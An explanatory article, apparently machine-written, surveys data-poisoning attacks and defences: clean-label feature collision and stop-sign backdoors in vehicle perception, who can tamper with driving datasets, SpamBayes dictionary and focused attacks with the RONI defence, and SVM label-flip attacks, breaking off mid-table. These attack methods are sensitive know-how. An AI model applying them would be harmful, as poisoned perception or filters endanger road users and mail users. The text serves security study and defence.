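# Data poisoning: from attacks on support vector machines to the training data of vehicle perception

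## How poisoned training data changes a model, and where driving data is exposed

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who can change the examples can influence its behaviour. Researchers first studied the problem in computer security and later in image recognition, speech and text. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 100 papers from about fifteen years of this work, focusing on computer vision, and cited a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

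Vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving depend on such models for perception, the part of the software that turns camera images, radar returns and laser scans (LiDAR) into a list of objects, lanes and signs. If a poisoned perception model classifies some stop signs as speed limit signs, the planning software receives false information about the road and has little basis for rejecting it. Many people handle the data before it is used for training, and many of them work outside the company that builds the vehicle.

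### Fitting a model to labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers collect pairs of an input *x*, such as a photograph of a road sign, and a label *y*, such as "stop". For perception models, the label is often more than a word, such as a box around a pedestrian or a line along a lane marking. All these kinds of label are called annotations. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a neural network has millions of them.

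Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. For each example a program computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the data the total loss is low. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the goal as

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in\Omega}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in X}\ell\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,\rho(f)$$

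where *X* is the training set, Ω the family of functions that the developers allow, and ℓ the loss on one example. The term ρ(*f*) measures how complicated the function is, and the weight λ sets how strongly training penalises complexity, which discourages the model from memorising its examples. Nothing in the formula refers to the origin of a pair. A false example enters the sum on the same terms as an honest one.

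A model with low loss on its training examples can be expected to do well on new ones only if both sets come from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker with some control over either set can easily break it. Honest labelling mistakes can also weaken the assumption, but many of them push the model in different directions and partly cancel, whereas an attacker can make every false example push it in the same direction.

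A model with a single parameter shows how far one false label can shift a prediction. Suppose the model always predicts the same number for the sideways position of the lane centre, and training minimises the squared error. The best value is then the average of the labels. With 99 labels of 0 metres and one false label of 10 metres, the model predicts 0.1 metres. A false label of 100 metres moves the prediction to 1 metre, but a check that rejects any label beyond 2 metres limits the shift from one example to 2 centimetres. A neural network, by contrast, has enough parameters to fit a false example separately, so poison can change its output in one small region of its inputs and leave the rest unchanged.

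### Kinds of poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model and leaves the training data untouched. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) collects many driving examples, including one in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. The error stops when the mirror is removed. Poisoning puts the fault in the model's parameters, so it reaches every vehicle that receives it and lasts until someone retrains or repairs the model.

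Poisoning attacks aim to cause different kinds of error, which Cinà and colleagues illustrate with a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an availability attack, the poison shifts the boundary between the two classes so far that the model misclassifies stop signs in general. Ordinary testing would reveal this, because accuracy falls for all users. It is also unclear how well the attack works on modern networks. The clean-label versions that succeeded against deep networks assumed that the attacker could alter a high share of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues regarded a practical availability attack on such networks as an open problem.

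A targeted attack barely changes the model's decision boundary except around particular inputs. The model might read every stop sign correctly except the one at a certain junction, which it classifies as a speed limit sign. The attacker does not need to alter that sign. A backdoor is a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output only when a trigger is present. For example, the model might classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it has a certain sticker, and correctly otherwise. The attacker therefore has to both poison the training data and put the sticker on a sign. Testing the model on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contain the sticker.

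Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the labels are wrong. In dirty-label poisoning, a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it might be labeled "speed limit", and a reviewer who opens the picture can see the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, the picture labeled "speed limit" does show a speed-limit sign, so a reviewer would approve both the picture and the label.

Clean-label poison works because a neural network does not compare pictures as people do. Its earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer decides on the basis of those numbers. One method, which researchers call feature collision, starts with an ordinary picture *x* of a speed-limit sign and a target picture *z* of a stop sign. The attacker searches for a faint change δ to the pixels of *x* that minimises

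$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where φ is the part of the network that computes the features. The altered picture still looks like a speed-limit sign, but its features nearly coincide with those of the stop sign. When developers then train the last layer, it learns that this spot in feature space means "speed limit", and the target falls into the same spot. The method has a weakness: it loses force when the attacker does not know φ exactly, or when the developers retrain φ along with the last layer.

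*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) divides the field differently. Its single heading of data poisoning corresponds to five separate entries in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, including clean-label backdoors and targeted poisoning.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

An attacker who wants the most harmful poison has to reckon with the fact that the defender trains afterwards. Cinà and colleagues express this as one optimisation inside another. With their symbol for the model's architecture left out, it reads

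$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L(\mathcal{V},\theta^{*})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta},\,\theta\big)$$

The second half describes the defender. $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean training data, and $\mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}$ is the set of examples the attacker controls, with the changes δ applied. The defender cannot tell the two apart, and chooses the parameters θ to minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ on both together, giving θ*. The first half describes the attacker, who chooses δ to maximise the trained model's loss *L* on a set of inputs $\mathcal{V}$. The attacker must choose δ from the set Δ, which might contain only changes too faint for a reviewer to see. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also chooses the labels of the poisoned examples.

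For an availability attack, $\mathcal{V}$ is a sample of ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker now minimises $L(\mathcal{V},\theta^{*})+L(\mathcal{V}_t,\theta^{*})$, where $\mathcal{V}_t$ contains the target inputs with the labels the attacker wants the model to give them. The first term keeps the model accurate on other inputs. An attacker on the road cannot control the light, distance or weather in which a car's camera will see the target, so the attack has to work across a range of views. The attacker therefore optimises over sample views and hopes the result carries over to the views the camera captures. Gupta and Passerone also limit the number of poisoned examples, which they call a budget, and require the poisoned dataset to stay statistically close enough to the clean one to pass data checks. Under a budget, availability attacks typically need broader access to the data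 than targeted attacks, which can succeed with a few well-chosen examples.

The nesting makes the problem expensive. To know exactly how good one candidate poison is, the attacker must train a model on it, and to improve the candidate the attacker must train again. Calculus offers a shorter route in principle, since the attacker could compute how the final loss responds to a small change in the poison:

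$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta^{*}}\cdot\frac{d\theta^{*}}{d\delta}$$

The first factor is routine to compute. The second is how far the end point of an entire training run moves when one pixel of one training image changes. In the toy lane model the answer is 1/100, because the fitted value is an average of 100 labels. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, are regular enough to have an exact formula, but deep networks are not, and two training runs on identical data can end at different parameters because they started from different random values. The two levels also conflict, because the defender lowers the loss on data from the same source as the data on which the attacker tries to raise it.

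Attackers in the research literature therefore use approximations. Some trace the training run backwards step by step, which saves computation but assumes a fairly smooth loss. Others optimise the poison against several networks with different starting values and training lengths, so that it does not depend on the details of one training run. A third method looks for poison that moves the parameters in the direction the attacker wants at each training step, so that ordinary training carries out the attack. Cinà and colleagues report that this method works on deep networks trained from scratch, even on large datasets. Many backdoor attacks skip the optimisation and instead stamp a fixed pattern on some images and change their labels. This takes very little computation, but the attack may be less effective and easier to detect.

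### Threat models and measures

A poisoning result is hard to interpret without its threat model, the stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The goal includes both one of the aims above and the error the attacker wants, which can be any wrong answer or a specific one such as "speed limit".

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they are attacking. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its parameters. This is rarely realistic, but it gives defenders a worst case to test against. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a grey-box attacker as one who may know the model and its training data but not the defence around it. A black-box attacker has no access to the victim's model and usually prepares the poison on a surrogate, a model the attacker trains on similar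 data, expecting that poison which works on the surrogate will also work on the victim's model. Many targeted attacks also require the attacker to know in advance which inputs the model should get wrong. Cinà and colleagues found that earlier papers often left this assumption unstated.

Access covers what the attacker can add or change in the training data, and how much of it. Someone who can alter pictures but not labels is limited to clean-label attacks, and Barreno and colleagues note that careful labelling by hand can impose this limit. Experiments have often assumed that the attacker can poison a large share of the data. Ramirez and colleagues give just under 30 per cent of the training set as the usual upper limit, and Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10 per cent as a small amount of poison. By that standard, a million poisoned frames in a driving dataset of ten million would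 still count as a small amount.

The poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned, needs to be reported with the number of poisoned examples. One hundred poisoned images make up 1 per cent of a research dataset of 10,000 images but 0.01 per cent of an industrial dataset of a million. Planting them may take much the same work in both cases, even though the two rates suggest very different attacks. In detection tasks, the rate also depends on whether it counts scans or objects, because a single LiDAR scan can contain dozens of labelled objects of which the attacker has changed only one.

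Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Availability attacks lower it, while targeted attacks and backdoors aim to keep it equal to that of an unpoisoned model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Interpreting this rate requires testing an unpoisoned model on the same inputs, because a sticker that covers half a sign may cause any classifier to fail, even one trained on clean data.

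### Who can write to a driving dataset

Gupta and Passerone group the weak points of a vehicle's vision system into data, model and input surfaces. The data surface includes the training, validation, test and calibration sets, as well as the storage and connections that hold and carry them. They judge the inputs to be the most exposed, because a printed patch is cheap and an attacker needs access only to the street, whereas poisoning generally requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. They base this ranking on a comparison of published attacks, without incident counts. How far it holds for poisoning depends on who has privileged access, which varies by pipeline stage.

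The data pipeline for autonomous driving is a loop. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists its steps as capturing data from vehicles, selecting the valuable part, annotating it, training, validating and deploying. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues call the loop a data flywheel in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), because the deployed model's mistakes go back for relabelling and into the next round of training.

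Driving data is first exposed to poisoning when it is recorded. Some of the data comes from the companies' own test cars and the rest from customers' cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's system has taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data. The fleet operator controls the sensors and the upload, and an intruder on the connection could alter recordings in transit. But the images show public roads, so a person can affect the raw data without any credentials by setting up a strange sign at the roadside. That person cannot choose the label or be sure that a passing car will record the scene or that anyone will keep the recording.

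Fleets record far more than anyone can annotate, so software on the vehicle uploads only certain events, and other software searches the uploads for scenes to use. A pipeline by Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm filters recordings using metadata, OpenStreetMap data and models that match images to text descriptions. The engineers who write the filters can influence the selection, as can the suppliers of the matching models and, less directly, the volunteers who edit the map. They could change what the perception model learns without forging an image, by causing a kind of scene to be left out. Selection also favours rare scenes, so someone who stages one has a better chance of getting it into the training data.

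Human annotation gives outside firms access to the dataset. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that several of the driving companies interviewed often passed labelling to specialist firms or to crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of European suppliers, includes an annotation company at the second tier, so two contracts can separate the carmaker from the annotators. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images and video for the automotive industry, and with managers of annotation companies in countries including Kenya, Nepal and the Philippines. Annotators have privileged access, but usually only to the labels, so dirty-label poisoning is the natural attack at this stage. One wrong label is poor evidence of intent, because even well-known public datasets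 contain many honest labelling errors.

Models increasingly produce the first draft of a label. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists human experts, labelling algorithms and large end-to-end models as alternative sources of initial annotations. In the pipeline of *DriveFoundry* (2026), fixed rules and a vision-language model (a model that handles images and text together) propose annotations of driving decisions, people correct them, and the verified corrections are used to improve both the data and the annotation model. Whoever trained or supplied the annotation model can therefore influence every label it produces, and anyone who corrects its labels also influences future ones. A poisoned annotation model would also make consistent errors, so a check for inconsistency would miss them.

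Humans review only some automatic annotations. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends automatic annotation followed by fine annotation of selected samples. If a dataset contains 100 poisoned examples and reviewers open a random 1 per cent of it, they have about a 63 per cent chance of opening at least one poisoned example. With 20 poisoned examples, the chance is about 18 per cent. These figures overstate the chance of detecting clean-label poison, because a reviewer may open a poisoned example and still approve it.

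Developers also use datasets and models that others have prepared. Public datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes come annotated, and their publishers, or anyone who controls the copy a developer downloads, can alter them. Starting from pretrained weights, the parameters of a network that someone else has trained, shortens training considerably. Developers usually keep the downloaded feature layers and train a new last layer on top, so any backdoor in the feature layers can carry over. A contractor hired to do all the training has even more opportunity to tamper, because it can poison a copy of the data that the customer never sees and only has to return a model that is accurate on clean data.

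Synthetic data and augmentation enlarge the training set further. Simulators such as CARLA generate scenes that are too rare or dangerous to stage, so the people who build the simulated objects and write the scripts can also alter the training data. Augmentation adds rotated, rescaled or brightened copies of existing images, so one poisoned image planted before this step can become ten by the time the model is trained.

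Retraining gives the attacker further chances to poison a model. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes the cycle at Tesla: specialised mechanisms detect a network's errors, the fleet collects matching data, software labels it and updates the tests, and the retrained network first returns to the cars in shadow mode, in which it runs without steering. The same cycle can remove poison if someone recognises the error it causes. Detecting such errors depends heavily on whether the tests are independent of the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which training and test recordings often revisit the same places. In that work, measured performance fell significantly once researchers separated the locations. The problem is worse if one compromised vendor labels both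 the training and test sets, because the test set then also contains the attacker's labels and a poisoned model is marked correct for reproducing them.

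## A spam filter broken by one per cent of its mail

Most people who can alter a driving dataset have privileged access to it. Poisoning a spam filter may take only an email address, because the filter learns from the mail its users receive. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Earlier attackers had mostly tried to get advertising past a filter, but the Berkeley group trained the filter to block legitimate mail.

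An attacker might have two reasons to want a filter to hide real messages. If it hides enough of them, its user will switch it off and then see every advertisement. A company bidding for a contract might also want a competitor's offer to end up in the customer's spam folder, which few people open.

### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get some messages into the victim's training data, which they call the contamination assumption. They imagine an organisation that filters all its users' mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter about once a week. If the organisation retrains on all incoming mail, any message the attacker sends will enter the training data. If staff label the training mail by hand, they will correctly label the attack messages as spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker must also make the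 current filter misclassify the attack messages, which the group thought possible.

They let the attacker write any message body but not choose the headers, and they always had SpamBayes learn the attack messages as spam. The attack is therefore a form of clean-label poisoning. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, thought that only the most sophisticated users could realistically tell whether a particular spam message would damage the filter.

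### An earlier dispute, and a taxonomy

SpamBayes is a Bayesian filter, meaning that it uses word counts to estimate how likely a message is to be spam. People in the industry had argued for years about whether spammers could poison such filters. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming observed that people's answers seemed to depend on what they were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, whose products were not Bayesian, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, who had Bayesian systems, claimed that it didn't.

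The dispute also mixed up poisoning with evasion. Many of the published tests were of evasion, in which innocent words are added to a spam message so that a trained filter will let it through. Stern, Mason and Shepherd did alter the training data in 2004, adding common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. Graham-Cumming's poisoning attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

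The Berkeley group's taxonomy keeps such cases apart by asking three things about an attack:

- **Influence.** In a causative attack the attacker changes the training data. In an exploratory attack the attacker only sends inputs to a trained model and may watch how it responds.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful inputs through the filter, and an availability attack makes it block legitimate ones.
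- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of them.

Most researchers now call causative attacks poisoning, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* explicitly links the two terms. The meaning of "availability" has changed more. The Berkeley group uses it for any attack that blocks legitimate mail, even a single message, whereas Cinà and colleagues use it for attacks that raise a model's overall error.

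Barreno and colleagues illustrate a causative integrity attack with a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that considers only which words appear cannot distinguish the two, so if it learns to treat the harmless message as legitimate, it may also let the advertisement through.

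### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and learns how strongly each token indicates spam. Its users call legitimate mail "ham". The raw score of a token *w* is

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain *w*. A score near 0 points to ham and a score near 1 to spam.

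Suppose the training set has 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word occurs in 100 of the ham messages and 5 of the spam messages. Its score is 5/105, or about 0.05. The attacker now sends 101 messages containing the word, and SpamBayes learns them as spam. There are then 5,101 spam messages, 106 of which contain the word, and the score becomes

$$\frac{106/5101}{106/5101+100/5000}\approx 0.51$$

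The word no longer helps the filter tell whether a message is ham. The scores of rarer words change more. A word found in 10 ham messages and no spam goes from a score of 0 to about 0.91, so it becomes strong evidence of spam. The score of a word that occurs in nearly every message hardly changes. The attack therefore most affects names, jargon and other uncommon words that help the filter recognise a user's real mail.

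SpamBayes adjusts the raw score for words it has seldom seen:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is a preset starting score, and *s* is the weight given to that score. With a small *s*, the adjustment has little effect on the score of a word found in 105 messages.

To classify a new message *E*, the filter takes at most 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test that pools many separate pieces of evidence:

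$$I(E)=\frac{1+H(E)-S(E)}{2},\qquad H(E)=1-\chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_{w}\log f(w)\Big)$$

The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, where *n* is the number of tokens used. *S*(*E*) has the same form, with 1 − *f*(*w*) in place of *f*(*w*). *H* is close to 1 when the tokens point to spam, and *S* when they point to ham. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. The word in the example used to move messages towards ham. At 0.51 it drops out of the calculation, and a message that loses enough such words ends up labelled "unsure" or even spam. Nelson and colleagues regard "unsure" as nearly as bad for the user as "spam", since someone still has to check the unsure messages by hand.

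### The dictionary attack

The best attack message for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail contains every possible token. Under the filter's formulas, adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing any other word's score, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score, so more words can only help the attacker.

Nobody can send such a message, but Nelson and colleagues simulated it and compared it with two practical substitutes. One contained the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and the other the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words. The ordinary mail came from a public research collection of 92,189 messages, based on emails from the energy company Enron with spam added. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages,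 half of them spam, and tested it on messages not used in training.

With 101 attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of ham as spam or unsure. The Aspell list did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings of real correspondence. The simulated ideal attack quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, also tried a shorter list of 25,000 Usenet words and a training set of 2,000 messages, 75 per cent of them spam, and found that poisoning 1 per cent of the training set still made the filter unusable.

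The 1 per cent is a share of messages, and Nelson and colleagues point out that the attack messages were very long. With 204 attack messages, 2 per cent of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. In both cases the poison made up more than 85 per cent of the training tokens. SpamBayes counts each message once for every different word it contains, so a single dictionary message changes the counts of 90,000 words, far more than an ordinary email does.

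In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, an attacker would need 90 messages to cover the Usenet list once and 9,090 to cover it 101 times, almost as many as the training set contained. Covering the shorter list 101 times would still take 2,525.

Mason, who had co-written the 2004 test with Stern and Shepherd, also said that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. Nelson's 2010 thesis reproduces real emails that he found "suspiciously similar" to dictionary or focused attacks. They contained many rare words and advertised nothing, but the resemblance does not establish that anyone sent them to poison a filter.

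### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs far fewer words. In the bidding example, the attacker could send the customer spam containing the names of competing companies, their products and their employees. Once SpamBayes has learned to treat these words as signs of spam, it is more likely to filter out a competitor's offer. Most other mail is unaffected, so the customer has little reason to suspect the filter.

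Nelson and colleagues chose 20 random ham messages as targets and attacked each one separately. The filter had 5,000 clean training messages, to which the attacker added 300 attack messages. The paper calls this 16 per cent of the original training set, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000. To represent partial knowledge, the simulated attacker guessed each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. When that probability was 30 per cent, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

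Guessing only some of the words works because the scores of the guessed words rise far more than the scores of the missed words fall. Each attack message raises the total number of spam messages, which slightly lowers the score of every word the attacker missed. In the earlier example, the score of a word missing from all 101 attack messages would fall only from 0.048 to 0.047, while the score of a word they contained would rise from 0.05 to 0.51.

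The group's publications give different figures for the strength of the attack. In the 2008 paper, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time with 100 attack messages and half the words guessed. Barreno's thesis from the same spring, which averages over 200 runs, gives nearly 100 per cent for the same number of attack messages. In a later test by Barreno and colleagues, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and 1 per cent poison, the filter still classified only 5.8 per cent of targets as ham when the attacker knew half the words. The later results suggest that 32 per cent is too low, but none of these publications explains the difference.

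In both attacks, SpamBayes learned the attack messages as spam. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam into the victim's inbox. In his thesis, Nelson calls it the pseudospam attack and tests it with attack messages that the filter learns as ham (legitimate mail).

### Reject On Negative Impact

The group's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much each message harms the filter. The defender trains one filter on a small set of messages and a second on the same set plus the message being tested. Both filters then classify a quiz set of messages whose correct labels are known. If the second filter makes clearly more mistakes, the defender leaves the message out of the training data.

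A single message makes a visible difference only in a small training set; among 10,000 messages, its effect would be hard to see. In a set of 50 ham and 50 spam messages, a word that appears in one ham message and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding one dictionary message raises the score to about 0.5 for every such word on its list.

Nelson and colleagues first tried RONI with 20 training messages and 50 quiz messages, averaging over five random draws. Training on any dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam. But the gap was only 2.4 messages, and the test included just 120 ordinary spam messages.

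Barreno and colleagues ran a larger test, with inboxes of about 1,000 messages and training and quiz sets of 100 messages each. They derived the threshold from the normal variation between clean messages, rejecting any message whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than the median. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. The table gives their results for 1 per cent poison, or about ten attack messages per inbox.

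| Training data | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell attack | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet attack | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Simulated ideal attack | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Any of these attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

RONI also rejected about 3 per cent of ordinary messages, which accounts for the small loss of accuracy on ham. Accuracy on spam rose from 80 to 87 per cent, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had led the filter to misclassify spam.

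RONI did much worse against the focused attack, rejecting only 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words and 25 per cent when the attacker knew all of them. In the second case, only 21 per cent of the target emails were classified as ham, even with RONI in place. RONI catches dictionary messages more easily because they disrupt the filtering of every kind of mail, which shows up in any quiz set, whereas a focused message affects one future email, and the quiz set may contain nothing like it. A defender could help RONI catch focused attacks by adding messages to the quiz set that resemble those an attacker might want to block, but would have to guess which those are.

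The group also tried resetting the thresholds for "ham" and "spam" after each round of training, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises all scores together. This stopped the filter from labelling ham as spam, but it then labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when poison made up only 1 per cent of the training mail.

RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in the larger test, because the defender had to train several filters for every message. It may also reject a new type of spam that a user has labelled correctly, because that spam differs from earlier spam. SpamBayes is quick to retrain because it only counts words, but retraining a large neural network for every example would take far too much computation. Later data filters therefore mostly look for other signs of poison, and developers compare models trained with and without the data only when they are checking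 whole data sources.

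## Support vector machines: flipped labels and one crafted training point

SpamBayes counts words, so an attacker can fairly easily predict how one more message will change each word's score. The effect of a new example is harder to predict with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds its boundary by solving an optimisation problem over the whole training set. A false example may move that boundary a long way or not at all, depending on where the other examples lie. Biggio, Corona and colleagues count SVMs among the most popular classifiers for detecting malware, network intrusions and spam in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). Researchers could also calculate which false examples do the most damage, because the mathematics of SVMs is regular enough.

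### How an SVM chooses its boundary

An SVM separates two classes, labelled −1 and +1. In its simplest form it computes

$$f(x)=w\cdot x+b$$

and assigns *x* to the positive class if *f*(*x*) is at least 0. The vector *w* sets the direction of the boundary and the number *b* its position. Many boundaries may separate the same training points. The SVM picks the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest point on either side, and this distance is the margin.

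Suppose an SVM is trained on six points on a line, with negatives at −3, −2 and −1 and positives at 1, 2 and 3. The boundary falls at 0, halfway between −1 and 1, and the other four points don't affect it. If an attacker adds a point at 0.8 labeled negative, the closest points of opposite classes become 0.8 and 1, so the boundary moves to 0.9 and the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.1. The SVM will then misclassify a genuine positive at 0.5.

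This is a hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training point correctly, so one false label can dictate the boundary. In practice, developers use a soft-margin SVM, which may violate the margin at a price. The price is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)). It is zero for a point well inside its own class's territory and rises in a straight line as the point moves towards the boundary and past it. Training minimises

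$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big)$$

A small *w* gives a wide margin, and the constant *C* sets how heavily the SVM weighs violations against the margin's width. With *C* = 1, the false point at 0.8 moves the boundary only to 0.5, and the SVM misclassifies that point.

The solution has a convenient form. Each training point receives a weight α between 0 and *C*, and *w* is the sum of α<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> over all the points. The weights divide the training set into three groups:

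- **Reserve points** have α = 0. They lie on the correct side, beyond the margin, and removing one changes nothing.
- **Margin points** have a weight between 0 and *C* and lie exactly on the edge of the margin.
- **Error points** have α = *C*. They lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

In the example with *C* = 1, the points at 0.8 and 1 are error points with weight 1. Those at −1 and 2 are margin points with weights of about 0.16, and the remaining three are reserve points. The cap on α also limits an attacker, because no single point can contribute more than *C* times its own length to *w*.

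An SVM can also draw curved boundaries. It replaces the product of two points with a kernel *K*, a function that measures how similar the points are, so that

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b$$

With the linear kernel, *K* is the dot product of two points and the boundary is straight. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart, so each training point mainly affects its neighbourhood.

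### Flipped labels and the kernel correction

An attacker who can change labels but not examples has to choose which labels to flip. Anyone with an account on a collaborative spam filter has this kind of access, because the filter learns from the labels its users assign. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, gave its users the same access by asking them to confirm its decisions.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker can subvert an SVM by flipping training labels. Their method generated many candidate sets of flips and kept the most harmful one. It favoured reserve points, which the clean SVM classifies with confidence, because a flipped reserve point is likely to become a margin or error point after retraining and so start to influence the boundary. The method also drew a random boundary and preferred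 flips that agreed with it, so that the flips would all turn the SVM's boundary the same way.

The three researchers also proposed a defence, a correction to the table of numbers from which training computes the weights. Its entries are

$$Q_{ij}=y_i\,y_j\,K(x_i,x_j)$$

Suppose each label has an independent probability μ of being wrong. The product of two points' labels then averages (1 − 2μ)² times its true value, or 0.64 times if μ is 10 per cent. A label multiplied by itself is always 1, whether or not it is wrong. The defender therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry of *Q* by (1 − 2μ)². This penalises large individual weights, so training spreads the weight over more points and relies less on any one of them.

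The correction assumes that wrong labels occur at random, but an attacker has no reason to flip labels at random. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tested the corrected SVM against flips chosen to do the most damage. It resisted random errors but, in their words, "still greatly suffers" from the chosen ones.

### Choosing the most damaging flips

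Finding the best flips is a version of the attacker's two-level problem, with each label either flipped or kept. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to pick 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert started an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

Their practical method, called ALFA, replaces the attacker's goal with one that is easier to compute. Let *S* be the clean training set, *S*′ the same set with some labels flipped, and *g*(*S*′, *f*) the training loss of a classifier *f* on *S*′ plus a penalty for its complexity. ALFA looks for flips, within a fixed budget, that minimise

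$$g(S',f_{S'})-g(S',f_S)$$

The first term is small if an SVM trained on the flipped labels fits them well, and the second is large if the original SVM fits them poorly. Flips that meet both conditions move the boundary far from its original position. ALFA alternates between two easier problems: training an SVM on the current flips, then choosing better flips for that SVM. It usually converged within 5 to 10 rounds, which took about three seconds for 300 examples.

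ALFA selects labels that the poisoned model fits well, so a reviewer who trains a model on the suspect data and inspects the examples it fits worst may miss them. An SVM trained on separate, trusted data would be more likely to expose them.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler ways of choosing which labels to flip: at random, nearest to the boundary first, and furthest from the boundary first. They used artificial two-dimensional data, with a straight or curved line between the classes. The table gives the test error after flipping 20 of 100 training labels.

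| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
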